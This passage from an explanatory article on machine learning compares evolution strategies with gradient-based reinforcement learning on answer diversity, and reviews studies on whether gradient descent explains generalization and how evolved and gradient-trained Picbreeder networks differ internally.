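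The variety in the ES model's answers helped even without a program to check them. When the final answer was chosen by a vote among each model's own answers, ES overtook reinforcement learning as the number of answers grew. Hayes and colleagues work in the same lab as Qiu, but Ba and colleagues, who work elsewhere, found the same pattern.

The reason ES preserves variety is less certain. Ba and colleagues point out that a population of different models covers more problems than repeated attempts by one average model. If one model always fails a problem and another solves it half the time, one attempt by each has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, while two attempts by a model with the average success rate of 25 per cent have only a 44 per cent chance. But ES produces a single model, and their proof that this model keeps the advantage needs the extra assumption that the final update closely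 preserves the population's success rates. A simpler explanation may be that ES changes the model's answers less on the task it is learning. Schweighofer and colleagues found that, on Countdown, GRPO changed the word probabilities far more than ES did for the same accuracy.

Using both methods in turn can combine their strengths. On the harder mathematics problems, half a run of ES followed by half a run of GRPO gave a pass@1 of 52.3 per cent and a pass@32 of 79.2 per cent. However, the same order gave the Llama model its worst pass@32, so it does not work reliably.

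### Does gradient descent explain generalization?

Large networks can fit their training examples in countless ways, many of which would fail on new examples. Researchers have often suggested that gradient descent favors the solutions that generalize. Training without gradients tests this directly, because if a network trained that way generalizes, gradients can't be the reason.

Ping-yeh Chiang and others ran this test in 2023 with a method they called guess and check. They drew all the weights at random, kept the network if it classified every training example correctly, and otherwise drew again. If a random network has a 50% chance of classifying each example correctly, fitting 16 examples with two possible labels takes about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 takes about 4 billion, so the method works only for very small training sets.

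On small sets of images, the networks found this way were about as accurate on new images as those trained by gradient descent. Other gradient-free searches gave similar results. Chiang and others concluded that solutions that generalize take up more of the weight space, so almost any search is likely to find one.

Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein disputed part of this conclusion in 2024. They also compared random networks that fit the training data with networks trained by gradient descent, but varied the size of the networks. Making the networks wider improved generalization under gradient descent but not under random sampling, so this benefit comes from the optimizer. Making them deeper hurt generalization similarly under both methods, which suggests the architecture is responsible. Both studies used very few training examples, and guess and check can't answer the question for larger datasets.

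### The same picture from a different network

Two networks can also produce the same output in very different ways. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and others studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from variations that NEAT generated. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one network encodes one picture. Kumar and others then used gradient descent to train networks with the same layout to reproduce some of these pictures.

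The copies produced almost the same images as the originals but represented them differently inside the network. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the copy, changing one weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made no visual sense. Kumar and others call the copy's internal structure a fractured, entangled representation. They suggest that large models may have the same flaw, which could make it harder for them to generalize or to keep learning.

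The comparison doesn't show that gradients caused the difference, because the two training processes also differed in other ways. Picbreeder's visitors had no target picture, and each network descended from a long line of simpler pictures that someone had found interesting. Gradient descent had to match one finished image from the start. A 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley suggests that having a target from the start matters a great deal. When they gave Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm existing Picbreeder images as targets, it failed to reproduce them.
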